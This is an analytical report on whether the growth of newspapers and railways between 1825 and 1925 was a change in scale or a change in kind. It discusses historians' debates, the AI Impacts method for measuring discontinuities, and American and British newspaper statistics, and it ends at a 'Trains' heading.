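# Scaling or rupture? Newspapers and railways from 1825 to 1925, and what they imply for claims that the internet or AI is unprecedented

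## What grew between 1825 and 1925, and what do historians dispute about it?

Between 1825 and 1925 newspapers and railways grew from small businesses into systems that reached most people in Europe and North America. In 1825 a leading London daily sold several thousand copies, and the first public railway to use steam locomotives ran about 25 miles, from the Durham coalfield to the river port of Stockton. By 1925 the biggest dailies sold more than a million copies each, and trains ran on every inhabited continent. Historians agree that this growth happened but dispute how to describe it. Some see scaling, meaning more, faster and cheaper versions of things people already did. Others see a rupture, a change in kind that no quantity of coaches, sailing ships and hand presses would have produced.

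In the mid-nineteenth century, "communications" covered both the circulation of news and the long-distance movement of people and goods, as Tworek and John explain in *Global Communications* (2019). People then would not have thought newspapers and railways an odd pair.

### News and travel in 1825

In 1825 almost everything that crossed land moved at the pace of an animal. A coach needed four or six horses, changed every 6 to 12 miles. The English reckoned on one horse for each mile of a good toll road, according to an extract from the historian Tim Blanning in Thingfinder's *Transportation as communication* (2016), so a 200-mile service needed about 200 horses. In the 1830s the 80-kilometre coach journey from Munich to Augsburg still took seven or eight hours, according to Johnston's *The Telegraphic Revolution*, a study of nineteenth-century Germany.

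At sea, sailing ships carried nearly all the traffic. A few steamers had begun making short crossings such as Dublin to Holyhead, which *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, dates from 1820. The historian Daniel Walker Howe writes in *What Hath God Wrought* (2008), an FPRI essay on the United States between 1815 and 1848, that long-distance passengers mostly went to the port and waited for the next loaded ship to leave. One New York firm had sent ships to Liverpool on fixed dates since 1818, but scheduled sailings were still a novelty.

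News had to travel the same way. A letter moved only as fast as somebody carried it, so transport "essentially was communication", as Cummings puts it in *Information* (2016). Howe's example is the War of 1812. Two days before the United States Congress voted for war over British restrictions on American shipping, the British government announced their repeal, but nobody in Washington knew. The war's last great battle, at New Orleans in January 1815, took place two weeks after negotiators in Belgium had signed the peace treaty.

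The one exception was the optical telegraph that the French state had run since the 1790s, a chain of towers whose operators passed coded signals from one to the next by sight. Tworek and John credit it as the first long-distance medium faster than a horse. At its height in the early 1850s, the network had 556 towers and covered more than 2,900 miles. Private citizens had little access to it.

Newspapers were about two centuries old by 1825. Compositors still set every page by hand, letter by letter, much as Gutenberg's workshop had done. Most printers also still worked a hand press, though *The Times* of London had switched to steam about ten years earlier. Papers were expensive. In Britain a stamp duty of fourpence a copy pushed the usual price to about sevenpence, so readers often shared a copy or went to a coffee house to read one.

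### A short chronology

Most of the steamship and cable dates below come from Tworek and John. The European press dates come from van der Hoeven, Lesage and Zierenberg's *Mass Media and Popular Culture in Modern History (ca. 1800–1900)*.

- 1825: The Stockton and Darlington Railway opens. Locomotives haul coal; for the first few years horses pull most of the passenger coaches.
- 1830: The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opens and carries passengers by steam. Britain builds roughly 6,500 miles of line over the next twenty years, and by mid-century some trains reach 50 miles an hour, according to CCCOnline's *Transportation and Communication*.
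- 1833: The *New York Sun* goes on sale for one cent and starts the penny press, the cheap dailies sold on American city streets.
- 1835: Charles-Louis Havas founds a news agency in Paris, a firm that gathers news and sells it on.
- 1840: A regular steamship service begins between Britain and the United States, two years after the first Atlantic crossings under steam.
- 1844: Samuel Morse sends a message by electric telegraph from Washington to Baltimore.
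- 1851: A telegraph cable crosses the English Channel. A lasting one crosses the Atlantic in 1866, and another the Pacific in 1902.
- 1876: Alexander Graham Bell patents the telephone.
- 1880s: The Linotype, a machine that casts type from a keyboard, makes typesetting about six times faster.
- 1914: Four French newspapers each sell more than a million copies.
- 1920s: Regular radio broadcasting begins, in the United States in 1920 and in Britain in 1922.

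A list of firsts shows when something became possible but not who could use it. For decades after 1866, fewer than a hundred businesses regularly used the Atlantic cable, and almost everyone else wrote letters.

### The dispute

The historian Jürgen Osterhammel called telegraphy and railways a "fundamental break" with the past. In *The Transformation of the World* (2014), he describes how, by 1910, an economic shock in Johannesburg, Buenos Aires or Tokyo was felt at once in Hamburg, London or New York. Faster horses probably could not have produced that. But in the same passage he describes trade and finance as "more" integrated than in the early modern world, which is a difference of degree.

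Howe draws a similar line at 1844. He writes that neither Alexander the Great nor Benjamin Franklin had known anything faster than a galloping horse. This is true of Franklin, who died in 1790, but less true of the next generation, which had the optical telegraph.

Other historians doubt that the break was so clean. *The Impact of Communications in Global History* (2021), a chapter in Mathias Albert and Tobias Werron's book *What in the World?*, quotes Osterhammel's phrase and raises four questions about it: what type of break it was (political, economic, cultural, technological or social), how anyone would measure the "before" and the "after", what stayed the same, and why historians claim such effects for the telegraph but not for wireless. The chapter argues that the new networks often deepened existing international connections "rather than remaking time and space anew".

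An incident that Johnston found in the Bavarian archives offers some evidence for both sides. At 6.40 am on 13 April 1859, the telegraph office at Augsburg station received a message from Munich for Ernst von Lerchenfeld, the head of the regional government. The king was coming through by train at 7.35 and wished to see him. The train needed about two hours for a journey that had once taken most of a working day, and the telegram overtook it. But a messenger then took twenty minutes to carry the telegram 1.6 kilometres into town, and waited ten more at the house for a signature. Lerchenfeld reached the station in time, and the king's train was late anyway. Lerchenfeld complained afterwards that telegrams often lay at the office for an hour or more. Johnston concludes that railways and telegraphs built on older networks, which carried on alongside them, and that the gain in speed reached different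 people and places at very different times.

The argument for continuity is old. In July 1923 Thomas H. Dickinson reminded readers of *The New York Times* that earlier publics had "extravagantly hailed and extravagantly anathematized" the theatre, the novel and the newspaper. Revolutions in Communication's *Introduction to Media History* (2025) uses the remark as its epigraph.

The dispute is confusing because several historians who play down the railway and the telegraph do believe in a revolution, but an earlier one. Behringer (2006), in *Communications Revolutions*, sees its main driver as the postal services of early modern Europe, which moved people, goods and information faster and gave rise to a new understanding of space and time. He ranks the change with the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions and thinks it is still going on. For the United States, Richard John points to the mail,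 the stagecoach, the optical telegraph and the newspaper in an interview published as *The Historical Role of Communications Networks* (John and Jin, 2021). He dates the making of that network to 1792–1835. So a historian can find only scaling between 1825 and 1925 and still hold that a rupture happened a generation or three centuries earlier.

### A phrase with many dates

The expression "communication revolution" goes back, according to Johnston, to a three-page piece by Robert G. Albion (Johnston's footnote calls him Roger) in the *American Historical Review* of July 1932. It has never had one settled meaning. Behringer (2007), in *La »révolution des communications« au début des temps modernes*, complains that twentieth-century sociologists, busy with film, radio and television, narrowed "communication" to the spread of messages and left out transport, which older German economists such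 as Karl Bücher and Werner Sombart had included. Anyone who uses the narrow sense will look for the revolution in the press and the telegraph, and may not count the railway.

Historians also disagree about when the revolution in transport and communication took place, and some of the periods they propose do not overlap. *The Transport Revolution 1750-1830* (Duckman, 2012) places Britain's transport revolution almost entirely before the steam railway. Howard Schonberger's *Transportation to the Seaboard*, a book on American foreign policy reviewed by Warren (1972), applies the phrase "communication revolution" to 1860–1900. *Market Revolution* (2004) gives 1825–1860 for the roads, canals, railways, post and telegraph that drew the American economy together. The sociologist James Beniger (1986) traces what he calls a revolution in control to the late nineteenth century, when industry had outgrown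 the old means of managing it.

No school of historians treats 1825 to 1925 as a period. The span runs from the opening of the Stockton and Darlington Railway to just after broadcasting began. This report uses it to test what newspapers and railways changed over a century, and different dates could lead to a different conclusion.

Suppose the test began in 1700. Bogart, in *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain*, finds that British freight charges fell by 95 percent in real terms between 1700 and 1870. In that series the railway arrives three-quarters of the way through, after turnpikes and canals, and it looks like the latest in a run of improvements. Someone who starts in 1825 sees steam and falling prices together and may credit the first with all of the second. (Bogart's single figure does not settle how much of the fall came before the railway, and that is the part that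 matters.)

Starting in 1792 would have a similar effect for the United States. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville toured the country in 1831–32, and the busy traffic in news he described moved by stagecoach. If the account starts in 1844, the electric telegraph seems to have no precursors. John once put this to James Carey, the media scholar who had done most to present the telegraph as the moment when communication separated from transport. John's own candidates for that moment were the optical telegraph and the postal distribution centres that the American post office set up in 1800. Carey knew about the optical telegraph, and the two agreed to disagree.

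The closing date matters as much, as radio shows. Engineers first developed radio to carry telegraph and telephone messages across water from one point to another, as Field notes in *Communications*, an overview of the American industry. A test that stopped in 1900 would therefore treat radio as an extension of the telegraph. By 1925 stations were sending speech and music to anybody with a receiver, and the case for a change in kind looks stronger. Even that is open to argument, since Field also counts newspapers as a form of broadcasting because they have one sender and many receivers.

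The railway again looks less important if the period is extended to 1970. *Die Verwandlung der Welt* (Osterhammel 2009, the German original) places the largest globalising push in the history of transport after the Second World War, above all from the 1960s, when long-distance flights were no longer only for politicians, managers and the rich. Osterhammel adds that some parts of Asia and Africa skipped the railway age and went straight from human and animal power to the Land Rover and the aeroplane. A comparison ending in 1925 would capture very little change in transport in those places.

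Starting in 1825 probably biases the result more than ending in 1925 does, and the bias is towards rupture. The 1825 start leaves out the decades when turnpikes, canals and postal networks were already making movement cheaper and faster. A fair test has to include that earlier growth and estimate how far it would have gone without steam or electricity.

Arguments about the internet and AI now draw on this dispute because they depend on the same comparison. The sociologist Manuel Castells, whom Wenzlhuemer (2010) quotes, called the end of the twentieth century one of the "rare intervals in history" when everything is transformed, whereas Tworek and John trace the foundations of the digital age to the steam and telegraph networks of the mid-nineteenth century. A claim that AI has no precedent likewise assumes that the newspaper, the railway and the telegraph changed society less, or in a different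 way.

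## What separates growth in scale from a change in kind?

A technology can change society more than earlier ones did, or it can change society in a different way. People who call a technology unprecedented often mean both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Scaling is growth in the amount, speed or reach of something people could already do, or a fall in its cost. A rupture is a change in what people can do, or in how they organise it, that no amount of the old means would have produced.

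The hard part of that definition is "no amount of the old means". The economist Joseph Schumpeter illustrated it by saying that nobody gets a railway by adding one mail coach to another. This is true of the vehicles but less obviously true of the journey, since the train from Munich to Augsburg took the same passengers to the same place as the coach, only sooner. Whether the railway looks like a rupture or like scaling therefore depends on whether one compares vehicles or journeys.

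### Four tests

The simplest test is whether anybody could do the thing before, at any price. Tworek and John apply something like it when they write that steam and electricity let merchants, for the first time, ship large quantities of goods overseas on a regular schedule and exchange information faster than a ship could sail. The claim about information holds up well, at least for oceans. The claim about schedules is weaker, because some sailing ships already kept fixed dates, and steam added volume to a service that merchants already had. A narrow enough description will also make anything look new. Going from Liverpool to Manchester by steam train was new in 1830, though plenty of people had already made the trip by other means.

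A rupture can also lie in how people run an activity. The historian Wenzlhuemer (2010), in *Telecommunication and globalization in the nineteenth century*, argues that information came to follow a "completely new logic" once the telegraph sent it as signals. One of his examples is the single-track railway. Before the telegraph, a train was often the fastest thing in the district, so no warning could get ahead of it, and a company could hardly run trains both ways on one track without risking a collision or leaving the line idle for long stretches. With a telegraph beside the track, a clerk could report a train down the line before it arrived. This worked because the message travelled faster than the train. If trains and messages had both become ten times quicker, the line would have been just as hard to manage.

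Wenzlhuemer argues that neither its network nor its speed made the telegraph a change in kind. The post was already a network, with relays and switching points, and the economic historian Yrjö Kaukiainen had shown that messages between continents were getting faster for decades before the undersea cables.

In a 2007 article in the *Journal of Global History*, Wenzlhuemer classed the railway as an increase in quantity and the telegraph as a change in quality. A letter on a train travels at the speed of the train, just as a letter in a coach travels at the speed of the coach. The railway made both letter and vehicle faster but did not change the relation between them. This distinction is sensible for someone who studies communication, but an economist who cares about the cost of moving a ton of coal inland has no particular reason to start from the relation between messages and vehicles.

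A break may also show up in the figures as a jump off the earlier trend. If a quantity rises slowly for a century and then triples in a year, the old trend cannot explain the increase. The size of the jump shows how surprising the change was, but not why it happened or whether it mattered to people.

The remaining test is whether people could have gone back. One sign that they could not is that the new thing has driven out the old. Schumpeter thought innovation normally worked this way. Kurz (2012), in *Schumpeter's new combinations*, summarises his view as the new eliminating the old in competition, not simply growing out of it. The railway meets this standard better than the telegraph, because it put long-distance mail coaches out of business, while people went on posting letters after the telegraph arrived. This reverses Wenzlhuemer's ranking. But people may be unable to go back even when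 the old survives. A merchant house that had reorganised its trade around the cable could not easily return to waiting for ships. Plain growth can be irreversible too, since a city of a million people cannot go back to living off the farms within a day's cart ride.

### Is more information ever something new?

The best-known objection to inferring a new kind of society from growth comes from the sociologist Frank Webster. In the late twentieth century, many writers held that rich countries had become "information societies", a label Webster wants to drop in *Theories of the Information Society*. If there is just more information, he writes, it is "hard to understand why anyone should suggest" that people face something radically new. There are many more cars than in 1970, but that does not justify speaking of a "car society". He also complains that the usual measures, such as the number of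 white-collar workers or information's share of GDP, assume a point at which the new society begins, but nobody specifies it.

Webster is less sceptical than this suggests. Karvalics (2010), in *How to defend the original, multi-criteria theories of Information Society*, collected Webster's statements in order to attack them, and in one of them Webster singles out as most persuasive the version of the idea that rests on the role of theoretical knowledge. That version concerns the kind of information people rely on, not the amount. Karvalics objects that no theorist of the information society ever claimed that more information alone makes a new society, and that writers such as Daniel Bell used several criteria together. That may be fair to Bell, but Karvalics concedes that politicians and business leaders have used phrases that come close to the claim, and Webster's objection still holds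 against them. It also holds against anyone who tries to establish a rupture between 1825 and 1925 by adding up miles of track and newspaper copies.

Wenzlhuemer quotes the objection and treats it as central. He answers that greater capacity can sometimes, "under specific circumstances", lead to a change in quality. His example is the microprocessor, which let computers handle much more information in the same time. This purely quantitative gain made it practical to digitize more and more kinds of information and then to copy, alter and send them. However, he does not specify the circumstances, and without them his answer could be used to defend almost any claim of novelty.

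### Measuring a jump in years

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains how to measure the size of a sudden jump in technological progress. The group looked for such jumps in 38 technological trends because it wanted to know whether AI might advance suddenly.

1. Choose something measurable, such as the tonnage of the largest ship, and collect its record over time.
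2. For each new point in the record, decide what the trend had been until then. The researchers normally assume a straight line or steady percentage growth, and take the average rate over a stretch of the record that seems to belong together.
3. Work out how many years that trend would have needed to cover the new advance.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed since the previous point. The remainder is the discontinuity.

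In the group's own example, a quantity that had been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate that increase would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a burst that only makes up the ground lost in a century of stagnation does not count as a discontinuity.

AI Impacts reports jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and calls those of a hundred years or more "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the departure from it to mean much.

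With percentage growth the sum needs logarithms. Suppose the output of some trade has been growing 1 percent a year and then triples overnight. The old trend would have needed ln 3 ÷ ln 1.01 years to triple it, which is about 110, so the discontinuity is about 110 years. If the tripling took five years instead of one night, it is about 105. The result is very sensitive to what the trade was doing beforehand:

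| Earlier trend | Years the trend would need to triple | Size of an overnight tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 100 and adds 1 a year | 200 | Large |
| Grows 1 percent a year | 110 | Large |
| Grows 5 percent a year | 23 | Moderate |
| Grows 12 percent a year | Just under 10 | Too small to report |

The faster something is already growing, the harder it is for an invention to register as a break. The measure is therefore biased towards continuity in periods when everything is speeding up, as it was for much of the nineteenth century.

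The shape of the earlier growth curve matters as much as its steepness. For example, Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern*, which first sailed in 1859, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Lacking a long record of the world's largest ships, AI Impacts used the Royal Navy's battleships as a stand-in for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). By that measure, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship size normally grows by a steady percentage. But the battleships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

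It was also a commercial failure. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the ship apparently never filled its holds, ran at a loss for years and later laid telegraph cable. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for some forty years. A jump of four centuries, if that is the right figure, changed very little about how people used ships.

### The choice of metric

An invention can be a huge break on one metric but not on another. The Atlantic telegraph of 1858 was a jump of about two thousand years' worth of progress in the speed of a short message, but it brought no jump in bandwidth multiplied by distance, which measures how much information can be sent and how far.

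Even for the printing press, the evidence of a discontinuity is uncertain. Western European book production rose above its earlier trend afterwards, but the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, and Grace found jumps nearly as big in neighbouring centuries. The change in growth rate is clearer. Book production had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43, so it grew roughly fivefold in a century instead of twofold. A change in growth rate like this can matter more in the long run than a sudden jump, but the measure of discontinuity detects only the jump.

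Some kinds of metric show discontinuities much more often than others. Grace separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the product's purpose or to its value after costs. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. These figures overstate how common discontinuities are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. Metrics are also easy to rig, so AI Impacts excluded measures that somebody could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household discovered a cheap grocery.

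For newspapers, the possible measures include how many copies a press can print in an hour, the price of a copy, the number of copies sold per household, and the delay between an event and its appearance in print. A steam press might cause a sudden jump in copies per hour but hardly change the delay.

### When more becomes different

Wenzlhuemer's "specific circumstances" are easier to identify in a case Grace describes, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. AI Impacts scores this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean.

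Yet the range and speed of aeroplanes had both improved year by year. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the Atlantic. But it did not have the range for the crossing, which took a flight of some 1,600 miles. Once aeroplanes could fly that far, sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record at once. Gradual improvement had passed a threshold and made possible something nobody could do before.

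Newspapers have no threshold as clear as crossing an ocean. In an invented example, a country's daily papers sell one copy for every hundred households in 1825, and the number per household grows 5 percent a year, reaching one copy for every household by about 1919. The growth never departs from its trend, so the discontinuity is zero throughout. But an advertiser or a minister in 1825 can reach only a small class of readers, whereas their successors in 1919 can assume that nearly everyone has seen the same announcement by the evening. A household without a paper is normal in 1825, but by 1919 it misses what the neighbours are talking about.

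There is a decent case that growth in scale becomes a change in kind once nearly everybody takes part, because some activities work only then. An advertising campaign for a national brand of soap may be one of them.

One argument against a change in kind is that each reader was doing what readers did in 1825. Reaching nearly everyone was not entirely new either, since governments had long had clergymen read proclamations from the pulpit. Because people shared copies, readers outnumbered sales, and the country might have passed the threshold for readers decades before it passed the one for copies. Nor could anyone say in which year the change happened, because nothing in particular happens between 49 and 51 copies per hundred households. A change in kind doesn't need an exact date, just as night differs from day although nobody can name the minute at which dusk turns into night. But Webster's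 complaint about an unspecified point still applies in full.

On a strict reading of the definition, near-universal readership is scaling, since more copies of a newspaper are more of the old means. To show that it was a rupture, a historian would have to name something people did with it that no number of pulpits and shared copies could have made possible. People must actually have done it, since a use that had only become conceivable would not count. Putting the same report before a whole nation every morning is a plausible candidate.

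### What broke, and for whom?

A historian who identifies a break also has to say what changed. This is the first question Heidi Tworek raises about Osterhammel's phrase in *The Impact of Communications in Global History*. It matters because different parts of life can move in opposite directions. Tworek (2025) points out in *Communication technologies* that spoken radio spread in the 1920s and 1930s while the movement of people and goods declined. Measuring the flow of information would therefore show the world becoming more connected in those years, while measuring trade would show the opposite.

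A "before" is just as hard to identify. If only electric media count as communication technology, the history of global communication begins with the undersea cables of the mid-nineteenth century. If roads and postal systems count too, it goes back, in Tworek's account, at least to the relay post of the Mongol Empire in the thirteenth century. She also sees continuity in the communications landscape, which she calls "additive" because new systems join the old ones.

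She also discusses the people a network left out. In the United States of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, women, unfree people and Indigenous people could hardly use the post as enfranchised white men did. Some could not write, some could not pay, and some had no access to the network. This complicates the definition of scaling as more of something "people could already do", because it doesn't specify which people. A cheaper stamp might be scaling for a Boston merchant who already sent letters, but a new capability for the merchant's cook, who could not afford to send them before.

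Tworek and John had described a first in world history only a year before Tworek raised her questions about breaks. The two positions are compatible, because merchants could gain a new capability and then use it mainly to deal with places where they already traded. That would fit Tworek's view that the new systems often deepened existing connections.

She asks why historians credit wireless with less of a break than the telegraph, and the answer depends on the test. AI Impacts thinks radio was probably not a jump in message speed, presumably because cables had already cut the time for a short message so much. But wireless could reach a captain in the middle of the Atlantic, which no cable had ever done.

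## How much did newspapers grow, and what caused it?

In 1850 American publishers printed about 18 copies of newspapers and magazines per person, or one every three weeks. In 1925 they printed about 156, or three a week. The population had grown fivefold, so total output rose about 42 times. These figures are rough, and some depend heavily on what the compiler counted as a newspaper, but they are good enough to show when growth sped up and whether it did so when a new machine arrived.

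### The American figures

*Growth of Newspapers in the United States* (Dill, 1928) has the longest series. It traces the number of titles back to the *Boston News-Letter* of 1704 and takes circulation from the national censuses, which report it from 1850. The Census Bureau has a separate series for daily papers. The table combines the two, and the per-head columns show output divided by population.

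| Year | Population (millions) | Titles, all periodicals | Copies a year per head | Daily papers | Daily circulation (millions) | Dailies sold per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1704 | 0.3 | 1 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 1775 | 2.8 | 48 | 0.4 | 0 | – | – |
| 1790 | 3.9 | 106 | – | 8 | – | – |
| 1810 | 7.2 | 393 | 3 | 27 | – | – |
| 1828 | 12.2 | 852 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 1840 | 17.1 | 1,631 | 11 | 141 | – | – |
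| 1850 | 23.2 | 2,526 | 18 | 254 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 1860 | 31.4 | 4,051 | 30 | 387 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 1870 | 38.6 | 5,871 | 39 | 574 | 2.6 | 7 |
| 1880 | 50.2 | 11,314 | 41 | 971 | 3.6 | 7 |
| 1890 | 63.0 | 17,616 | 74 | 1,610 | 8.4 | 13 |
| 1899–1900 | 74.8 | 18,793 | 105 | 2,226 | 15.1 | 20 |
| 1909 | 90.7 | 22,141 | 128 | 2,600 | 24.2 | 27 |
| 1919 | 105.0 | 20,489 | 144 | 2,441 | 33.0 | 31 |
| 1925 | 115.4 | 14,065 | 156 | 2,116 | 37.4 | 32 |

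Dill used "newspaper" for every kind of periodical, so the count of titles for 1909 includes about 2,500 monthly magazines. The three columns on dailies are more reliable for newspapers in the ordinary sense.

Rounding also distorts the figures. The American Antiquarian Society's *The Early Nineteenth-Century Newspaper Boom* gives half a billion copies for 1850, or about 22 for each of 23.2 million people. The census total was 426 million, or about 18 per person.

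Differences in how newspapers were counted make the series inconsistent in two places. Before 1850, the totals come from several compilers who did not agree on what to count, so Dill's figures of 852 titles for 1828, 1,300 for 1830 and 1,258 for 1835 are not good evidence of a boom and a slump. In 1921, the Census Bureau raised the minimum amount of business a publisher needed to be counted from $500 to $5,000 a year. The number of titles counted fell by more than a third in two years, mostly because of the new rule. The count of weeklies halved, while that of dailies, few of which were below the new minimum, fell by about 4 percent.

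Publishers also supplied their own circulation figures. They had a motive to exaggerate, because higher circulation attracted more advertising, and nobody checked their claims systematically until advertising agencies set up an audit bureau around 1913, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Antebellum Newspaper Statistics*. The growth rates are still right if publishers exaggerated by a steady proportion, but too high if they exaggerated more as advertising became more valuable.

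### How fast, and how much of it was population?

Titles rose 166-fold, from 106 in 1790 to 17,616 in 1890. That is about 7.4 doublings, or one every thirteen and a half years. The US population doubled four times in the same period, so four of the doublings in titles matched population growth, and the other 3.4 increased the number of titles per person.

The same sum for copies, from 1850 to 1925, gives 5.4 doublings, of which population accounts for 2.3 and copies per head for 3.1.

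Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, divide the growth differently. In the largest American cities, daily circulation rose from 1.37 million in 1870 to 20.5 million in 1920. They calculate that if only circulation per head had grown, the total would have reached 4.27 million, accounting for 15 percent of the actual rise. If only population had grown, it would have reached 6.59 million, accounting for 27 percent. The remaining 58 percent can't be assigned to either cause alone, because it comes from there being more people who each bought more papers. Circulation doubled about 3.9 times, and population growth accounts for 2.3 of those doublings. Population's share is larger here than in the national figures because the cities grew faster than the country.

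Growth rates, in percent a year, show when things changed:

| Period | Titles | Copies printed | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790–1810 | 6.8 | – | 3.1 |
| 1810–1828 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| 1828–1840 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| 1840–1850 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 1850–1860 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 1860–1870 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 1870–1880 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 1880–1890 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| 1890–1899 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
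| 1899–1909 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 1909–1919 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The number of American newspaper titles grew as fast between 1790 and 1810, before printers had steam presses, railways or the telegraph, as it did in the 1870s, when they had all three. The number of copies grew fastest between 1828 and 1860 and again in the 1880s.

The 1880s look like the best candidate for a break, since daily circulation more than doubled in the decade. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years it puts progress ahead of the earlier trend. Daily circulation grew about 5.3 percent a year from 1850 to 1880, and at that rate the rise of the 1880s would have taken 16 to 17 years instead of ten. That puts the 1880s six or seven years ahead of trend, below the ten-year minimum for AI Impacts to report a discontinuity. Using only the 1870s as the earlier trend raises the figure to about 17 years. But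 the 1870s were a depression decade, after the financial panic of 1873, and much of the growth in the 1880s was probably catching up.

The late 1830s come closer to a rupture. Newspaper copies more than doubled between 1835 and 1840, as the penny papers spread, which put them about nine years ahead of the trend since 1810. That estimate relies on totals from different compilers, so the true figure could easily be four years or fourteen.

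### Cheap postage and taxed paper

The United States subsidised newspapers from the start. Under the Post Office Act of 1792, a newspaper travelled up to 100 miles for one cent and any greater distance for a cent and a half, while a letter cost between 6 and 25 cents, according to the US Postal Service's history *Postage Rates for Periodicals*. Printers could also send each other their papers free, which gave small-town editors national and foreign news to copy at no charge. Dill reports that by 1838 the Post Office was carrying the *New York Courier and Enquirer* for a cent and a half over a distance for which a letter of the same weight would have cost $1.75.

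Congress kept cutting postage for publishers. From 1851 weeklies travelled free within their own county, and from 1885 publishers paid one cent a pound for mail that cost the Post Office an estimated five to eight cents a pound to deliver. Between 1885 and 1915 the volume of this mail grew twelvefold, about twice as much as letters did. Postal officials thought that up to half of it did not qualify for the rate, because publishers disguised books as serials and advertising circulars as periodicals.

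The American Antiquarian Society ranks federal policy as perhaps the most important cause of the boom before 1850, but the effect of the 1792 Act is hard to see in the figures. Dill counts 38 titles in 1780 and 93 in 1788, a rise of about 12 percent a year, faster than in the two decades after 1792. Some of that earlier growth was recovery from the Revolutionary War. Cheap postage probably did more to sustain the growth and spread it into thinly settled country than to start it.

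Britain, by contrast, taxed newspapers in three ways. Besides the stamp on each copy, publishers paid a duty on paper and, after 1815, 3s. 6d. on every advertisement. According to *The English Press in the Nineteenth Century* (Innis, 1945), Parliament cut the advertisement duty in 1833 and the stamp and paper duties in 1836, then abolished the advertisement duty in 1853, the stamp in 1855 and the paper duty in 1861. Every copy still carried a penny of tax until 1855, so nobody could legally sell a newspaper for a penny and make money on it.

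Repeal had a large effect. *Introduction* (Hobbs 2018), the opening of a book on England's local press, gives newspaper sales of about 90 million copies in 1854 and 546 million ten years later. If sales had been growing at 4 percent a year before repeal, about the rate at which the number of English titles was growing, this sixfold rise would have taken 46 years. It took ten years, which makes a discontinuity of 36 years. The discontinuity would be less than ten years only if sales had already been growing by more than 9 percent a year.

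This is the clearest jump in any of the newspaper series, and it follows a change in the law. The two totals are not strictly comparable. The first comes from official stamp returns, and the second from a House of Commons speech by Edward Baines, who was arguing for more people to have the vote and had reason to present the public as well read. Even if his figure was double the true one, sales tripled in ten years. The end of the paper duty must also have contributed.

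Hobbs explains why provincial papers gained the most. The penny stamp had doubled as postage, so a London paper that went out by post got something for its money. A Preston paper that sold within a few miles of its office paid for a service it did not use. After 1855 only the copies that went by post had to pay. Provincial titles rose from 370 in 1856 to 723 in 1866:

| English titles | 1846 | 1856 | 1866 | 1875 | 1886 | 1896 |
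|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 131 | 152 | 226 | 314 | 434 | 499 |
| Provincial | 224 | 370 | 723 | 887 | 1,262 | 1,340 |
| Total | 355 | 522 | 949 | 1,201 | 1,696 | 1,839 |

Hobbs took these from trade directories, which missed some papers.

### Faster presses and cheaper paper

When *The Times* began printing by steam in November 1814, its output rose from 250 copies an hour to 1,000. By 1853 a later machine printed 12,000 an hour. But cheap mass newspapers did not appear in Britain for another forty years. Faster presses let publishers print more copies, but people still had to be able to afford them. Innis argues that while newspapers were heavily taxed, steam mainly helped *The Times*, which by mid-century sold far more copies than all the other London dailies together.

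American printers began adopting steam power in the 1820s, but most still did not have it in 1850. Dill says that only the larger offices used steam, and that all but the more prosperous papers used flat, hand-operated presses. Newspaper output still grew about 8 percent a year in the 1840s.

Later presses made large papers cheaper to print. In 1850 a press that carried its type on a revolving cylinder could make 12,000 impressions an hour and cost $20,000 to $25,000. By the 1890s a press fed from a continuous roll of paper could print and fold 24,000 to 48,000 twelve-page papers an hour and cost $40,000 to $80,000. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that the cost of the machine per page fell to about one-fifteenth of its earlier level. They assume that both kinds of press lasted equally long, which nobody has checked.

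Paper mattered more than presses to the price of a copy. Newsprint made up half the operating costs of the *New York Times* in its first year, 1851. The paper in one four-page issue cost about a cent, which was also the newspaper's selling price, so no improvement in presses could have made it much cheaper. Mills made paper from rags at the time, and demand for rags kept outrunning supply. In 1867 American mills began making paper from wood pulp. Between 1870 and 1910 the price of newsprint fell from about 25 cents a pound to about 5, after adjusting for changes in other prices. In Britain, according to Innis, paper fell from 18 pence a pound in 1800 to 6½ in 1859, and to as little as ¾ of a penny in 1900.

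The timing of cheaper paper also doesn't match a sudden jump in newspaper growth. Paper got cheaper from the 1830s, when machines replaced hand moulds, and its price kept falling through the 1870s, the decade when the number of American newspaper copies grew most slowly between 1810 and 1899. Cheaper paper seems to have kept lowering the minimum price publishers could charge. Gentzkow and colleagues find that the average reader's annual subscription to a city daily fell from about $72 in 1880 to $33 in 1920, in early-1980s dollars.

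### Trains

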